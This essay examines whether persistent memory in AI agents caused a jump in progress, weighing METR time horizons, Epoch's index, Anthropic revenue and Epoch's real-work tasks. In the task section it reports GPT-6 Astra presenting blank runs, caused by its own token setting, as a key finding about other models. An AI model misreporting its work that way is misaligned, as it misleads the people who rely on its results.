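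Epoch's index also moves slightly when the models haven't changed. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. A release would therefore have to move the index by clearly more than two points to count as a break.

The Remote Labor Index result is the least useful for this purpose. GPT-5 scored 1.7 percent in 2025, according to a reader's comment on Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). One old result can't show a trend, and today's models would probably do better. The reader attributes 46 percent of the failures to work below a professional standard and another 36 percent to incomplete or malformed files. Neither seems mainly due to forgetting, though a freelancer who knew the client might avoid some of the substandard work.

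### Was there a jump at any release?

For a measure that doubles every D months, AI Impacts' test becomes:

jump = D × log₂(new value / old value) − months elapsed

If D is four months, a release that doubles the measure overnight delivers four months of progress at once. It would have to multiply the measure by eight to deliver a year of progress.

The steepest recent step in the table is from Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 to Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, when the horizon went from 290 minutes to 719:

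4 × log₂(719 / 290) − 2.4 = 5.2 − 2.4 = 2.8 months

This jump happened just as OpenClaw was becoming popular, but persistent memory can't have caused it. METR runs each task six times independently, so nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. The size of the jump also depends on which model you pick. GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same month as Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 6.5 hours, slightly behind the trend by the same formula.

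After ChatGPT gained access to past chats in April 2025, the horizon rose from 110 minutes to only 137 by August, which was slower than the trend. In August, Greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, but without "any very large jumps."

Anthropic's revenue doesn't show an obvious break either. It grew about tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the company had added "another few billion" in January. Tenfold annual growth from $9.5 billion would add about $2 billion in the first month, so January was on the trend or somewhat above it. Yearly figures would hide a small jump in any one month, but if agents had improved enough for companies to hand over whole jobs, the effect on revenue should have been visible.

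### What made progress faster

Progress did speed up, though. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds that a line with a bend fits the data better than a straight one. The growth rate changed at about the same time that million-token context windows and ChatGPT's first memory feature arrived.

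*METR Time Horizons* attributes the growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. That hadn't happened by November 2026, when Faisal reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, credits greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with reasoning and tool use.

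Long context windows may have contributed, because adapting to a mistake requires remembering it. METR's typical long task is to debug a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Context windows provide this memory only within a session.

Part of the acceleration may come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so this could have exaggerated their progress then, but it can't explain why growth stayed fast afterwards. Other choices in the analysis matter less. In ErnestScribbler's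 *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though an error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares several possible curves, one of which has separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It would be hard to separate models by memory in the same way because, unlike reasoning training, memory can be present in one product and absent in another that uses the same model.

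Revenue growth has also sped up, partly for a reason unrelated to technology. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, attributes the faster growth to Anthropic's rising share of total revenue, since Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Suppose one company earns 80 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 20 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

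### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most recent acceleration is in scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

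Other factors probably mattered more than memory in late 2025, although Anthropic had released its memory tool that September. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before, AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the increase. Memory may contribute to that share through agents that keep notes on earlier experiments. But agents that write code or run experiments within one session would also contribute, and the estimate doesn't separate the two.

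The data may also contain a one-off jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that they fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump alone, but dprkay's fit also includes faster growth. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the same month it opened memory for company agents to public testing. Sales data couldn't separate the effects of the two, but the index scores models on benchmarks, so any jump in it almost certainly came from the model rather than from memory.

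### Which failures would memory fix?

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Graders applied the standard they would expect of an employee. Hong and colleagues report that in October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the full standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again scored 65 percent, but Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent. If the graders were equally strict in both rounds, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points within weeks, and neither Fable model had months of experience at Epoch to draw on.

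These tasks should favor the argument that memory is the missing piece, because Epoch's employees know its style, past projects and readers. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. A note from an earlier pilot could have prevented this. But the agent then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models, when it should have checked its own settings after seeing so many blanks. With memory, the agent would avoid repeating the token mistake, but it could easily misinterpret the results of a new setup error.

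Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Storing the examples for longer wouldn't have helped, since they were already available. Several months of corrections from a designer might have helped, if the agent could learn from them. That kind of learning is closer to what Patel means by learning on the job.

In the November round, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. A record of Epoch's past work might help a model avoid repeating old ideas, and editors' comments might gradually teach it what Epoch considers important. Settling for a first attempt has little to do with memory. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which could make memory harmful. An agent that chooses its own examples would save its cluttered chart and copy it next time, just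 as the agents that stored all their work copied their wrong answers.

Models have become reliable enough to use for some tasks without any advance in memory. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Rival explanations

There are at least six explanations for why memory brought no clear jump, and each predicts something different.

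| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Adoption lags | Controlled tests show a large gain at once, and revenue follows slowly |
| Better models and memory arrived together | Removing memory costs little, while going back to an older model costs a lot |
| People had already worked around the lack of memory | Gains are small where the knowledge was written down and larger elsewhere |
| Benchmarks rarely span sessions | Agents become more useful at work while benchmark scores stay on trend |
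| Other limits remained | Agents still fail when they have all the facts |
| Memory came in weak versions | Gains grow as memory improves, and a jump may still come |

As an example of slow adoption, Amodei told Patel that any developer can start using Claude Code in minutes, but a large company first has to involve its lawyers, set security permissions and rewrite old software. Patel replied that "diffusion is cope." He argued that companies pay people more than $50 trillion a year even though hiring is slow and risky, while an AI can read all of a firm's messages in minutes. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, so adoption is still catching up. But slow adoption can't explain the modest results in controlled tests, where researchers switched memory on.

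Good evidence suggests that agents improved because of better models rather than memory. Vending-machine and Pokémon agents with the same memory tools did far better with stronger models, while adding memory to the same models usually helped less. The main exceptions were tasks that simulated chores, shopping and experiments.

Coding agents fit the idea that people had already worked around the lack of memory, and Patel's podcast may now be another example. In 2025 he complained that models picking clips for him never improved. A sponsor's message with his September 2026 episode describes his team using a bot that suggests edits and clips with the help of "a file of my preferences." An advertisement is weak evidence, but the file supplies some of what he had to keep explaining.

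Benchmarks rarely span sessions. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer who has little background knowledge. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50 percent. An agent that remembered what had worked could raise this to about 67 percent when the same tasks were repeated, but METR's score wouldn't reflect that gain.

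The best evidence that real work depends on something these tests leave out comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which used data OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. Their models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80 percent success. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

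Missing local knowledge could account for much of that gap. On four issues, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If a model is at the same disadvantage, and OpenAI measures tasks by the time its own staff need, that would leave a factor of about 2 to 7 for everything else. Four issues is a small sample, so this is a rough guess, but it is one of the better reasons to think that good memory would be very valuable.

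Some of the remainder is probably judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models tried to design evaluations that METR could use, and its staff judged none of them useful. Someone who had worked at METR for a year would have an advantage at that task, but models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, which requires hardly any local knowledge. Schulman likewise told Patel in September that models get held back wherever their judgment is worse or they can't check themselves well. Judgment is improving without a new kind of memory. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, where every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

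Weak memory remains a reasonable explanation for part of the shortfall. In the nut-allergy tests, perfect retrieval would have fixed about four in five of the best memory system's failures. But Codex got nearly half the questions about workplace traps wrong even when given only the relevant records, so better retrieval could not have fixed those errors.
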